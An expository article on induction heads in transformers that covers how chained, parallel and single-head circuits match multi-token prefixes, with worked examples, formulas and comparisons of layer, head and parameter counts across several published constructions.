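# Longer-prefix matching and n-gram induction heads

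## Induction heads and the problem of ambiguous matches

An induction head is a component of a transformer, the neural network behind large language models. It finds an earlier place in the text that resembles the current one and makes the model more likely to repeat what came next there. The simplest induction heads compare a single token. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and predicts, and can be a word, part of a word or a symbol. The same token can occur many times in a text with a different continuation each time, so one token is often not enough to predict the next. Some induction heads compare two or more preceding tokens. Researchers call these n-gram heads, higher-order induction heads or long-prefix induction heads.

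### Attention and the residual stream

A transformer keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for every position in the text. The vector starts as an encoding of the token at that position, and each layer then adds its results to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Layers communicate through the stream, because different layers can write to different parts of the vector and later layers can read what earlier ones wrote. The stream itself does no processing. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

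Attention heads move information from one position to another. A head computes a query, a key and a value vector from the residual stream at each position. The dot product of the current position's query with another position's key gives an attention score. In language models of this kind, a head can attend only to the current and earlier positions. The softmax function converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head then averages the values using those weights, applies a linear map, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. Because queries and keys determine where a head attends and values determine what information it moves, either part can be studied while the other is held fixed.

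### The two-head circuit

An induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which attends from each position to the one before it and writes that token's identity into the current position. The induction head, or matching head, uses the current token as its query and the stored preceding tokens as its keys. Where a key matches the query, the attended position holds a successor, the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. The matching head copies the successor, which raises its probability, so text of the form [A][B] ... [A] gets the continuation [B].

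A single head could not manage this in the same way. As Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, explain, one head working alone computes its score from the token it attends from and the token it attends to. Here the score has to depend on a third token, the one just before the attended position, and some earlier head must have put that information there. Accordingly, induction heads appeared in the researchers' two-layer models and never in their one-layer models. (One layer is not strictly ruled out. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025), a theoretical paper on the same circuits, cites a proof that a one-layer, single-head transformer can do the job only if its internal vectors are exponentially larger.)

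The circuit applies the same rule whatever A and B are, without relying on a stored table of which words tend to follow which. Elhage and colleagues tested this on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary facts about language don't help, and the heads still attended to the right successors. Olsson and colleagues then defined induction heads by their behavior on repeated random sequences. The head must attend to tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current "and/or recent" tokens, which they call prefix matching, and it must raise the logit of the token it attends to, which they call copying.

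The words "and/or recent" allow for longer matches, apparently on purpose. In a footnote, the same researchers report that the simplest heads match one preceding token, but that they often saw heads perform a fuzzy match over several. Elhage's group had noticed something similar a few months earlier. Some of their two-layer models developed a first-layer head that attended slightly further back than the previous token, presumably so that later heads could match further back too.

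### One token, two candidates

Suppose a model has to predict the next token in the sequence A B C D B E A B. The last token, B, has occurred twice before, once followed by C and once by E, so a head that matches only B finds both successors and has no basis for choosing between them. The pair A B has occurred only once before, followed by C, so a head that matches both tokens predicts C.

The table lists, for each position, its own token and the two tokens before it.

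| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | D | B | E | A | B |
| One back | – | A | B | C | D | B | E | A |
| Two back | – | – | A | B | C | D | B | E |

A previous-token head supplies the "one back" row. The matching head compares the current token, B, with that row and finds matches at positions 3 and 6, which hold C and E. If the model also has the "two back" row, the matching head can simultaneously compare the preceding token, A, with it. Position 3 matches in both rows, but position 6 matches only in the first because its "two back" entry is D.

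*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) gives a small set of weights that performs the one-token version. Each position's vector has three blocks, for its own token, the preceding token and the output. The first head gives a score of c to the preceding position and zero to the rest. The second gives a score of c to each position whose stored preceding token equals the current token. With c = 5, the softmax assigns positions 3 and 6 in the example a weight of 0.49 each and leaves a total of about 0.02 for the other six positions. As c grows, the two weights each approach one half, and the prediction approaches the observed frequencies. The researchers also trained small transformers, which ended up with attention patterns like those of the construction.

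Matching a single token can favour the wrong word, which is worse than a tie. Olsson's group illustrate induction with the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat ...", which an induction head tends to continue with "sat on the mat". By the time the continuation reaches "the", that word has already occurred three times, ignoring capitalisation, twice before "cat" and once before "mat". A one-token match therefore favours "cat" over "mat" by two to one, whereas matching "on the" leaves "mat" as the only candidate.

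In a comment published alongside Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, gave a rough estimate of how much of a real induction head's work the one-token rule covers. The group took induction heads from two-layer transformers and replaced their attention scores with an idealised rule: attend to the first token and to exact one-token matches. Removing a head altogether increases prediction error, and the idealised rule recovered about 65% of that difference. Including two-token matches recovered a further 10%, leaving about a quarter that fits neither rule. Replacing the previous-token head with exact attention to the previous token recovered 99%, so a simple rule describes that half of the circuit almost completely.

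### Counting successors

Matching and copying amount to a kind of counting that is much older than transformers. An n-gram is a run of n words or tokens. In *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain that n-gram models estimate how likely a word is after a given stretch of n−1 words by counting how often the stretch is followed by that word and dividing by how often the stretch occurs at all. Classical models count over a large training corpus, while an induction head counts over the text in the model's current context.

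Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers on Markov Data*, define this in-context version as the conditional k-gram model. Given a sequence $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the estimated probability that the next token is $x$ is

$$\hat{P}_k(x) = \frac{|\{i \in M_k : x_i = x\}|}{|M_k|}$$

where $M_k$ is the set of positions i, from k+1 to n, whose k preceding tokens equal the last k tokens of the sequence, and the vertical bars give the size of a set. The denominator counts these matching positions. The numerator counts how many of them hold $x$.

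For the sequence A B C D B E A B, n is 8. With k = 1, the matching positions are 3 and 6, so the estimate is 1/2 for C and 1/2 for E. With k = 2, only position 3 matches, so C gets probability 1. With k = 3, the last three tokens are E A B, which have not occurred before, so the denominator is zero and the estimator is undefined.

Much of the research on longer matches uses data for which the right value of k is known in advance. An order-k Markov chain is a random sequence in which the next token depends only on the last k tokens:

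$$P(X_{n+1} \mid X_1, \dots, X_n) = P(X_{n+1} \mid X_{n-k+1}, \dots, X_n)$$

Researchers typically draw fresh random transition probabilities for every training sequence, so the model cannot memorise them and has to estimate them from the sequence. On an order-2 chain, matching only one token ignores relevant information, while matching three excludes usable examples.

The corresponding attention head is a k-th order induction head. Rajaraman and colleagues define it as a head whose attention from the final position T is highest at exactly those positions n where the k tokens before n match the last k tokens of the sequence, that is, where $x_{n-j} = x_{T-j+1}$ for every j from 1 to k. In the example, a second-order head attends most strongly to position 3.

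This definition specifies only where attention is highest, so position 6, a partial match, may still receive some. As the attention scores are scaled up, the softmax in the limit divides all the weight evenly among the full matches, and copying from those positions then gives the conditional k-gram estimate. *What One Cannot, Two Can* treats k-th order induction heads and conditional k-grams as equivalent, which is right in that limit but only approximately right for a head with moderate scores. The definition is also not useful when there is no full match, since attention weights must add up to one and the head still has to attend somewhere. In the models that Elhage's group examined, heads without a match attended to the first token and did nothing.

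### What the number in the name counts

Papers use "2-gram" in different ways, which can make identical results look different. In the textbook sense, n is the number of tokens in the whole run, including the predicted one, so a bigram (2-gram) model looks one token back and a trigram (3-gram) model looks two back. Edelman and colleagues follow this usage, as do Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025) in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, whose k-gram estimator compares the last k−1 tokens. The conditional k-gram in the formula above instead compares the last k tokens.

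*In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the paper that uses the name "n-gram heads", follows both conventions. In its description of attention, n counts only the matched tokens, so a head that compares two tokens performs a 2-gram match and the original induction head performs a 1-gram match. In its tests of whether a network's internal vectors encode n-gram counts, n also includes the next token, so the count is of how often a token follows n−1 others.

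| Usage | One token must agree | Two tokens must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Jurafsky and Martin; Edelman and colleagues | 2-gram (bigram) model | 3-gram (trigram) model |
| Varre and colleagues | 2-gram estimator | 3-gram estimator |
| Rajaraman and colleagues; *What One Cannot, Two Can* | conditional 1-gram, first-order head | conditional 2-gram, second-order head |
| Akyürek and colleagues, describing heads | 1-gram match | 2-gram match |

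Counting the tokens that have to agree avoids the problem. In an m-token match, the last m tokens agree with m consecutive earlier tokens. Such matches supply the counts of a textbook (m+1)-gram model, and a head that performs them is an m-th order induction head. "N-gram head" is then a general name for any matching head that requires two or more tokens to agree.

### Longer matches are more specific and rarer

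Longer matches can resolve ambiguity, but they soon become rare, so a head may not do best by matching as many tokens as it can. Jurafsky and Martin show this with n-gram models trained on the works of Shakespeare. Random sentences from the models become more coherent as n increases, but by n = 4 the model has begun to reproduce its source, and one sampled sentence contains "It cannot be but so", which comes directly from *King John*. The vocabulary of 29,066 words allows about 844 million pairs and 7 × 10¹⁷ runs of four, but the corpus has only 884,647 words, so almost none of those runs of four occur in it. After "It cannot be", the whole corpus has six different continuations.

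A model's context is usually far shorter than the works of Shakespeare, so in-context counting reaches the same limit sooner. Suppose a sequence has 1,000 tokens from an alphabet of three symbols, and all runs of a given length are about equally common. Each single token then occurs about 333 times, each run of four about 12 times, and each run of eight about 0.15 times, so most eight-token prefixes would have no earlier match.

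Even when a match exists, there may be only one. In the running example, the two-token match gives C a probability of 1 based on a single occurrence, which is overconfident. If the sequence came from an order-2 chain over the five symbols A to E, with every set of transition probabilities equally likely beforehand, the best possible prediction comes from adding one to each count before dividing by the total (Laplace smoothing). C would then get (1 + 1)/(1 + 5), or one third, and each of the other four symbols would get one sixth.

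D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) criticize pure counting in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* because exact high-order matches are too rare to support reliable prediction, and any continuation that has not yet occurred gets a probability of zero. Classical n-gram models address this by using shorter contexts when longer ones fail. In the sequence A B C D B E A B, the last three tokens have no earlier match, the last two were previously followed by C, and the last one was previously followed by C and by E. A matching head does not have to choose one length, because its attention can give some weight to partial matches as well as full ones.

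## Collecting several preceding tokens with chained or parallel heads

A matching head can compare only tokens that earlier heads have copied to the positions involved. A single previous-token head copies one token into each position, which is enough for a one-token match but not for a two-token match.

### Which tokens each side needs

In the sequence A B C D B E A B, a matching head at position 8 scores positions 3 and 6 equally if it relies on a single previous-token head, because that head records the B before each position but not the token two places back.

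For a two-token match, the query at the current position $i$ must contain $x_i$ and $x_{i-1}$, and position 8 already has both. The key at a candidate successor $j$ must contain $x_{j-1}$ and $x_{j-2}$, but $x_{j-2}$ is missing. In general, to match k tokens, the query must contain the tokens 0 to k−1 places back, and the key must contain the tokens 1 to k places back.

This shift of one is needed because the head attends to the successor, the token just after the matching run. If the head compared the same offsets on both sides, position 8 would match position 2, since both hold B preceded by A. The head would then copy the B at position 2 instead of the useful token, the C that follows it.

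Every position in a language model acts as a query when the model predicts the next token, and as a key when later positions attend to earlier text. The same collecting heads therefore work at every position and supply information about the preceding tokens to both queries and keys.

### Chained heads

A second previous-token head, one layer after the first, can supply the missing token without attending any further back. At position n it attends to position n−1, where the first head has already written $x_{n-2}$, and copies that token into an empty part of the vector at position n. It has to copy what the first head wrote, because position n already holds a copy of position n−1's own token, $x_{n-1}$. The table shows what three positions of the running example hold at each stage.

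| Position | At the start | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | C | C, B | C, B, A |
| 6 | E | E, B | E, B, D |
| 8 | B | B, A | B, A, E |

At position 3, for instance, the second head attends to position 2 and copies forward the A that the first head put there. A matching head in layer 3 can then compare the B and A at the front of position 8's list with the last two entries at positions 3 and 6, and only position 3 matches on both.

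Each additional head in the chain adds a layer and extends the chain's reach by one token. Svete and Cotterell (2024), in *Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models*, use this chain to prove that a transformer with n−1 layers and one head per layer can reproduce any n-gram model exactly. Their proof assumes hard attention, in which a head gives all its attention weight to the highest-scoring position or splits it equally among tied positions.

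Their result concerns n-gram models with fixed probabilities, so only the part of the design that collects tokens carries over to induction. After gathering the last n−1 tokens, their transformer looks them up in a stored table with an entry for every possible sequence of that length, but a matching head doesn't need such a table.

### Copying windows over growing distances

In the plain chain, each new head moves only one token. A head can move more, because by the second layer every position already holds two tokens. If the second head attends two positions back instead of one, it can copy two tokens that the current position lacks.

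Rajaraman and colleagues build a transformer on this principle, with one head per layer. The heads in layers 1, 2 and 3 attend one, two and four positions back, and the distance doubles with each further layer. After ℓ layers, each position has access to a window of $2^\ell$ tokens.

After layer 1, the window at position 8 in the example is B, A, and the window at position 6 is E, B. The second head copies the two tokens from position 6 to position 8, which then holds B, A, E, B. These are its own token and the three before it. Position 3 gets only C, B, A because there are no earlier tokens to collect.

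Each head divides its attention equally between the current position and the earlier one, so it writes the sum of their two windows instead of the earlier window alone. Because the current position's window is still stored in another part of the vector, a linear map can subtract it from the sum. The matching layer does this subtraction when it computes its queries and keys, so no extra layer is needed.

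A k-token match needs k+1 tokens at each position: the k to be compared and the position's own token, which the head copies if the match succeeds. Collecting them takes $\lceil \log_2(k+1) \rceil$ layers, where the brackets mean rounding up. Rajaraman and colleagues give this as the total number of layers, but that appears to be one too few. The matching head needs another layer after the tokens are collected, so the total should be $\lceil \log_2(k+1) \rceil + 1$. For k = 1, their formula gives one layer, but their own construction has two. For k = 6, it gives three, which a lower bound in the same paper rules out for transformers of this type. With the correction, the necessary depth still grows only with the logarithm of the match length, which is their main point.

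### Parallel heads

The other option is to collect all the tokens in parallel, in one layer. A lag-h head fetches the token h places back, so a previous-token head is a lag-1 head. If the first layer has k heads, at lags 1 to k, a matching head in the second layer can use all k preceding tokens to find a match.

D'Angelo and colleagues write out the weights for this design. Each lag head scores positions by distance alone, giving a score of δ to the position h places back and zero to every other. Longer texts need a larger δ, because many zero scores together can outweigh one positive score. With δ = 5, a head at position 8 puts about 96% of its attention on the right place, but a head at position 1,000 puts only 13% there. Reaching 99% at position 1,000 requires a δ of about 11.5.

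After the first layer, the vector at position i is a stack of k+1 blocks:

$$h_i = (x_i, x_{i-1}, \dots, x_{i-k})$$

Each block is a one-hot vector, a list with one entry per vocabulary item that has a 1 for the token in question and 0 elsewhere. The dot product of two such blocks is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 if they differ. With k = 2 and the five symbols A to E, the stack has 15 entries, and the three positions of interest are

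$$h_3 = (C, B, A), \quad h_6 = (E, B, D), \quad h_8 = (B, A, E).$$

A plain dot product of $h_8$ with $h_3$ would compare B with C, A with B and E with A, and find no agreement. The matching head therefore puts a matrix between them that shifts the blocks by one. For k = 2 it is

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \beta_1 I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & \beta_2 I \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

where I is the identity matrix, rows refer to blocks of the query and columns to blocks of the key. The attention score from position i to position j is then

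$$h_i^\top W h_j = \beta_1\, x_i^\top x_{j-1} + \beta_2\, x_{i-1}^\top x_{j-2}.$$

The first column of W is zero because the key's own token, the possible successor, should not affect whether the head attends to it. The head copies that token through its value vector. The last row is zero because the oldest token at the query position has no counterpart in a two-token comparison.

From position 8, position 3 scores $\beta_1 + \beta_2$ because both preceding tokens match. Position 6 scores $\beta_1$, and positions 4, 5, 7 and 8 score zero. Positions 1 and 2 lack two preceding tokens, so the construction excludes them with a large negative score. If both match weights are 5, the softmax gives position 3 more than 99% of the attention and position 6 less than 1%. Smaller weights leave more attention for partial matches. A one-token head with the same weight divided its attention equally between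 positions 3 and 6.

The same circuit appears in trained models. D'Angelo and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on order-2 Markov chains over five symbols, and the first layer developed one lag-1 head and one lag-2 head. One of the models was a standard transformer with 64-dimensional vectors. In a simplified model whose weights are easier to read, the second-layer matrix had the shifted blocks in the formula.

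### Putting the shift in the first layer

The shift can be in the first layer instead of the matching head. In *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (2024), Nichani, Damian and Lee also construct a two-layer transformer with k heads in the first layer. At each position before the last, these heads copy the k preceding tokens. At the final position T, they copy the k tokens before position T+1, which the model has to predict, so the copied tokens include the final token itself.

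In the running example, the two heads write B and A at position 3, B and D at position 6, and B and A at position 8. The prefix at position 8 now lines up with the stored tokens at position 3, so the matching head can use a block-diagonal matrix to compare each block with its counterpart.

This works because the task requires only one prediction, at a final position known in advance. In a language model that predicts at every position, position 8 would have to store B and A for its own prediction, and the two tokens before it, A and E, for later positions to search. D'Angelo and colleagues' shifted matrix lets one stack serve both purposes.

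Nichani and colleagues note another side effect of storing the upcoming prefix at position T. The final position always matches itself, so its own token counts as one extra successor. This has little effect over a long sequence with many matches, but the eight-token example has only one genuine match, so C and B would each get a probability of one half.

Their construction handles any arrangement in which each position depends on k specified earlier positions, consecutive or not, with one head per dependency. Nichani and colleagues trained models on three such arrangements: the previous two tokens, the previous three, and the previous token together with one about halfway back to the start. In every case, each first-layer head came to attend to one of the dependencies. The researchers had to start from small random weights, because heads that start out identical receive identical updates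 and never specialise.

Handling positions individually takes many parameters, though. *What One Cannot, Two Can* gives the number of parameters in this construction as $(k + (k+1)^2)(S+T)^2 + T(S+T)$, where k is the number of tokens matched, S is the vocabulary size and T is the sequence length. For two-token matches over five symbols in a text of 1,000 tokens, that is about 12 million. The version by D'Angelo and colleagues stores one score per distance instead of a separate code for each position, and has about 3,400 parameters by a similar count.

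### Layers, heads and dimensions

The table compares the designs for a match of k tokens. The counts include the matching head and its layer.

| Design | Layers | Heads in total | Layers and heads for k = 2 | Layers and heads for k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, one token per link | k + 1 | k + 1 | 3 and 3 | 9 and 9 |
| Chain with doubling distances | $\lceil \log_2(k+1) \rceil + 1$ | $\lceil \log_2(k+1) \rceil + 1$ | 3 and 3 | 5 and 5 |
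| Parallel lag heads | 2 | k + 1 | 2 and 3 | 2 and 9 |

The three designs differ little for two-token matches. Each uses three heads, and the parallel design needs one fewer layer. They differ greatly only for long matches, where doubling needs far fewer heads than the other two.

The saving in heads is partly offset because each head has to move more information. A lag head moves one token, while the last collecting head in the doubling design for k = 8 moves a window of eight. A head in a mathematical construction can do this by copying the whole vector, but heads in practical models usually handle only a small fraction of the vector's dimensions.

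Doubling also needs longer vectors because it rounds the window up to a power of two. Rajaraman and colleagues' parallel construction has (k+2)S + k + 1 dimensions: k+1 blocks for the tokens, one for the output, and a few entries for position. With five symbols and k = 8, that is 59 dimensions. Their doubling construction needs 90 in the same case because it has room for 16 tokens, although the match uses only nine.

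Intermediate designs can combine chained and parallel heads. For example, if layer 1 has heads at lags 1 and 2, and layer 2 has heads at lags 3 and 6, each position holds three tokens after layer 1 and nine after layer 2. An induction head in layer 3 can then match eight tokens, so the whole circuit uses three layers and five heads.

Rajaraman and colleagues prove a limit on all such arrangements. It applies to transformers that consist only of attention layers, in which every layer before the last attends by position alone, regardless of the tokens. If layer ℓ has $H_\ell$ heads, the last of L layers cannot contain a k-th order induction head when

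$$(H_1 + 1)(H_2 + 1)\cdots(H_{L-1} + 1) \le k - 2.$$

A natural reading of the product is that each layer leaves a position with what it already had plus what each head copies to it, so the number of separate pieces grows by a factor of at most $H_\ell + 1$. A two-layer model of this type needs at least k−2 heads in its first layer, and the parallel design has k. With one head per layer, an eight-token match needs at least four layers, and the doubling design uses five. Both designs are therefore close to the best possible under these assumptions. The other components of a full transformer allow a single head to encode a whole prefix.

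The variety of designs makes it harder to recognise this mechanism in a trained model. In the plain chain, every collecting head attends one position back, so a researcher looking for a head that attends two back would find none and might wrongly conclude that the model matches only one token. Svete and Cotterell similarly conclude from their own constructions that looking at individual heads cannot settle whether a transformer has learned an n-gram model, because quite different arrangements of heads can compute the same one.

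### Keeping the order of the tokens

All of these designs assume that tokens from different distances go into separate parts of the vector. Transformers don't guarantee this, because heads add their outputs to a shared residual stream, where Nichani and colleagues point out that they can overlap. They analyze a disentangled transformer, which appends each head's output to the vector instead of adding it, and prove that an ordinary attention-only transformer can do the same computation if its vectors are long enough.

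Suppose instead that the lag-1 and lag-2 heads write to the same block, and that the query also adds its two tokens together. Take the sequence A B C B A D A B. The last two tokens are A B, which occurred once before, followed by C. The reverse pair, B A, was followed by D. With separate blocks, C's position matches the query on both tokens and D's position matches on neither. With a shared block, both positions hold the sum A + B and score 2, so the head cannot distinguish them and divides its attention equally between C and D.

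Repeated tokens cause the same problem. If B B occurred somewhere, the position after it would hold 2B, whose dot product with A + B is also 2. The pairs A A, A B, B A and B B would therefore all get the same score.

The subspaces for the two lags can overlap somewhat. Let ε be the dot product between the vectors that represent the same token at lag 1 and at lag 2, so that ε is 0 for fully separate subspaces and 1 for a shared one. For a query of A B, an earlier A B scores 2 and an earlier B A scores 2ε. With ε = 0.2, the scores are 2 and 0.4. Multiplying them by a match weight of 5 gives 10 and 2, so the correct position gets roughly 3,000 times as much attention as the reversed one.

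Giving the tokens different weights can also preserve order, even within a single subspace. The sum A + B loses order because both tokens have the same weight. If the nearer token had three times the weight of the other, A B would become A + 3B and B A would become 3A + B.

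## Collecting the whole prefix with a single head

A single attention head can collect a whole prefix by weighting its tokens unequally. A head's output is a weighted average of the tokens it attends to, so a suitable attention score for each distance produces the required weights. In the construction by Rajaraman and colleagues, the weight triples with each step back in the text, so the oldest token counts most, the reverse of the A + 3B example above.

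### Weights in powers of three

The head scores positions by distance alone. Within a window of k tokens, each step back adds log 3 to the score, and the softmax turns that into a factor of three. Positions outside the window get a far lower score and almost no attention. (The appendix by Rajaraman and colleagues multiplies these scores by a constant that tends to infinity, which would put all the attention on the oldest token. *What One Cannot, Two Can* adds the constant to the scores inside the window instead, which gives the intended weights.)

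A k-token match requires two such averages at every position n:

$$u_n = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=0}^{k-1} 3^i e_{x_{n-i}}, \qquad v_n = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{k} 3^{i-1} e_{x_{n-i}}, \qquad C = \frac{3^k-1}{2}$$

Here $e_x$ is the one-hot vector for token x, and C makes the weights add up to one. The query vector u covers the current token and the k−1 tokens before it, and the key vector v covers the k tokens before position n. These windows differ by the same one-position shift as in the designs with several heads.

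For k = 2, C is 4. In the sequence A B C D B E A B, the query at position 8 and the keys at positions 3 and 6 are

$$u_8 = \frac{B+3A}{4}, \quad v_3 = \frac{B+3A}{4}, \quad v_6 = \frac{B+3D}{4}.$$

All the tokens share one block of the vector, but their coefficients preserve their order. For a two-token prefix, four times a token's coefficient is 1 if the token fills only the nearer place, 3 if it fills only the older place, and 4 if it fills both. For longer prefixes, the base-three digits of the similarly scaled coefficient show which places the token fills.

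### Why the vectors have to be normalised

A plain dot product of these vectors can be higher for the wrong candidate than for the exact match. Without the division by 4, the query B + 3A has a dot product of 1 + 9 = 10 with its exact match. A position preceded by A A holds 4A, and its dot product with the query is 12.

Dividing each vector by its length fixes this. The dot product then becomes the cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and lower otherwise. The weights always have the same total, so two of these vectors point in the same direction only if they are identical, which means the same tokens occur in the same order. The position preceded by A A now scores 12/(4√10), or about 0.95, and the exact match scores 1.

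Layer normalisation, which transformers already have, can do the division. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. The constructions in both papers store each vector alongside its negative, so the mean is zero and the standard deviation is proportional to the vector's length.

The table gives the scores for the running example, with the keys multiplied by 4.

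| Position | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible successor | C | D | B | E | A | B |
| Two tokens before it | A B | B C | C D | D B | B E | E A |
| Key × 4 | B + 3A | C + 3B | D + 3C | B + 3D | E + 3B | A + 3E |
| Cosine with $u_8$ | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The full match, C, scores 1. The partial match, E, scores 0.1 because it matches only the nearer token, which has the smaller weight. A candidate preceded by A D would match only the older token and score 0.9. Positions 4, 7 and 8 match neither token but score 0.3, because each has an A or a B in the wrong place. Only a score of exactly 1 has a clear meaning, since lower scores do not rank candidates by how many tokens match.

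The first k positions need separate treatment because fewer than k tokens precede them. Position 2, for example, has only an A before it, so its key is A alone and it scores 0.95. To exclude such positions, the constructions store an extra number at each position, which is larger once k tokens precede it, and use it to raise the attention score. *What One Cannot, Two Can* also describes a simpler version without this extra number. In that version, if a text began with A and ended with A A, position 2 would count as a full match. The error becomes negligible in a long text with many real matches.

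### Near misses and numerical precision

The hardest candidates to reject differ from the query only in the newest token, which has the smallest weight. If all the tokens involved are distinct, the cosine for such a near miss is

$$1 - \frac{1}{1 + 9 + \dots + 9^{k-1}} = 1 - \frac{8}{9^k - 1}.$$

The gap between a full match and a near miss therefore shrinks about ninefold with each additional token. To separate them, the matching head has to multiply the cosines by a large factor before the softmax. The last column gives the factor needed for one full match to get 99% of the attention against 1,000 near misses.

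| Tokens matched (k) | Cosine of near miss | Gap | Factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9/10 | 0.1 | 115 |
| 3 | 90/91 | 0.011 | about 1,050 |
| 4 | 819/820 | 0.0012 | about 9,400 |
| 8 | 5,380,839/5,380,840 | 0.00000019 | about 62 million |

Parallel lag heads don't have this drawback, because every agreeing token adds its full match weight. A weight of 11.5 per token would give the same 99% at any k.

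Repeated tokens can bring the score of a near miss even closer to that of an exact match. For the query A A, a candidate preceded by A D scores 0.95 instead of 0.9, and the corresponding three-token case scores 0.997. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that, even with repeats, the normalised vectors of two different prefixes are at least a distance of $3^{-k}$ apart, so the cosine for a near miss is at least $9^{-k}/2$ below the cosine for an exact match.

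These gaps determine how much precision the construction needs. Representing a gap of this size, or the factor that compensates for it, takes a number of bits proportional to k. Averaging over a text of T tokens with an error of about 1/T takes roughly another log T bits. Rajaraman and colleagues therefore estimate that on the order of log T + k bits per parameter should be enough, but they offer this as a remark, and their proof does not bound the rounding error. *What One Cannot, Two Can* gives the same figure for its own constructions.

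Ordinary number formats reach this limit quickly. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, the largest value below 1 is about 0.996, so a cosine of 819/820 would round to 1 and a near miss on four tokens would look like a full match.

Powers of two would also preserve order, and Rajaraman and colleagues use them in their informal sketch. They would leave wider gaps, with near misses at 4/5 for k = 2 and 20/21 for k = 3, although the gaps would still shrink exponentially. But with powers of three, the oldest token has more than twice the weight of all the newer ones combined, so it is easy to pick out, which helps in removing a layer.

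### From three layers to two

Every position needs both u and v, because it acts as both a query and a key. In Rajaraman and colleagues' construction, the head in layer 1 writes u, the head in layer 2 writes v, and the head in layer 3 compares them. The vectors have 6S + 3 dimensions for a vocabulary of S tokens, regardless of the match length. With S = 5, that is 33 dimensions, whereas parallel lag heads need 59 for an eight-token match.

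The limit on attention-only transformers from the previous section doesn't apply here, because its proof assumes that queries and keys are linear functions of the tokens, and dividing a vector by its length is not linear.

*What One Cannot, Two Can* reduces the depth in two steps. The first step puts the heads for u and v side by side in layer 1, so the matching head can move to layer 2. The resulting circuit has two heads in layer 1 and one in layer 2 for any k, whereas earlier two-layer designs, such as Varre and colleagues', use a separate first-layer head for each lag.

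The second step removes the head that writes u and rebuilds the vector from v. This is the job of the MLP (multilayer perceptron), the part of a transformer that processes each position separately. It applies linear maps and a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The missing vector is

$$u_n = 3v_n + \frac{e_{x_n} - 3^k e_{x_{n-k}}}{C}.$$

Tripling v moves every token one place back, the last term removes the token that has left the window, and $e_{x_n}$ adds the current token. The current token is still in the residual stream, but the MLP has to recover the oldest token from v.

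At position 8 in the example, the head has written $v_8 = (A + 3E)/4$. The newer tokens have a combined weight of 1/4, so the MLP subtracts 1/4 from the coefficient of every token in the vocabulary. This leaves E with 1/2, A with zero and the rest negative, so only E remains after ReLU. Normalisation then raises its coefficient to 1. The MLP can now triple $v_8$ to get (3A + 9E)/4, subtract 9E/4 and add B/4, which gives $u_8 = (B + 3A)/4$.

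This gives a circuit with two attention layers and one head in each, for any match length. The main version also has three MLP layers between the attention layers, each with its own ReLU and normalisation. A shorter version has two MLP layers but also normalises the queries and keys inside the matching head. A standard transformer has just one MLP with a single hidden layer between attention layers, so the construction partly replaces attention depth with MLP depth.

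Removing the remaining collecting layer would be much more expensive. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer with H heads, d dimensions and p bits of precision can accurately compute in-context 3-grams only if

$$2pH + dp + 2 \ge T/3.$$

The proof uses "3-gram" in the textbook sense, so the bound already applies to two-token matches. With 16-bit numbers and a text of a million tokens, d + 2H would have to be at least about 20,800.

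*What One Cannot, Two Can* also compares parameter counts. The last column gives the results of the paper's formulas for five symbols and 1,000 tokens, with eight-token matches where the design allows them.

| Construction | Tokens matched | Attention layers | Heads in layer 1 | Parameters | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edelman and colleagues | 1 | 2 | 1 | $21S^2 + 3TS$ | 15,525 |
| Nichani and colleagues | k | 2 | k | $(k + (k+1)^2)(S+T)^2 + T(S+T)$ | about 91 million |
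| Rajaraman and colleagues | k | 3 | 1 | $15(3+6S)^2 + (S+T)(3+6S)$ | 49,500 |
| *What One Cannot, Two Can* | k | 2 | 1 | $9(3+6S)^2 + (S+T)(3+6S)$ | 42,966 |

The single-head parameter totals do not depend on k, but the table exaggerates their advantage. It omits the parallel design by D'Angelo and colleagues, which is far smaller than the one by Nichani and colleagues, so using a single head doesn't necessarily save parameters. The totals also don't reflect that the single-head designs need more bits per parameter as k grows.

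### What trained single-head models do

All of these constructions have hand-chosen weights. They prove that a transformer of a given size can represent a k-token match, but training may not find those weights.

Experiments by Rajaraman and colleagues suggest that training can at least find something equally effective. Edelman and colleagues had reported that their single-head models did no better than one-token matching on higher-order chains. Rajaraman's group trained single-head transformers for longer, on random chains over two symbols, and compared their loss (prediction error) with the best possible. Two-layer models learned chains up to order 4, and three-layer models learned chains up to order 8, the highest order tested.

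Both results exceed the limit for attention-only transformers with one head per layer, which cannot implement induction heads of order 4 or higher with two layers, or of order 6 or higher with three. This is probably because the trained models also had layer normalisation and MLPs. But a low loss shows only that the models predict well, and they could do so without weights in powers of three.

*What One Cannot, Two Can* provides more direct evidence in attention maps from two-layer, single-head transformers trained on two-symbol chains of orders 1 to 3. On order-3 chains, the first head's attention increased from one to three places back and dropped to zero beyond that. The construction predicts the same pattern, with weights of 1/13, 3/13 and 9/13. The second head's attention closely resembled that of an ideal three-token matcher.

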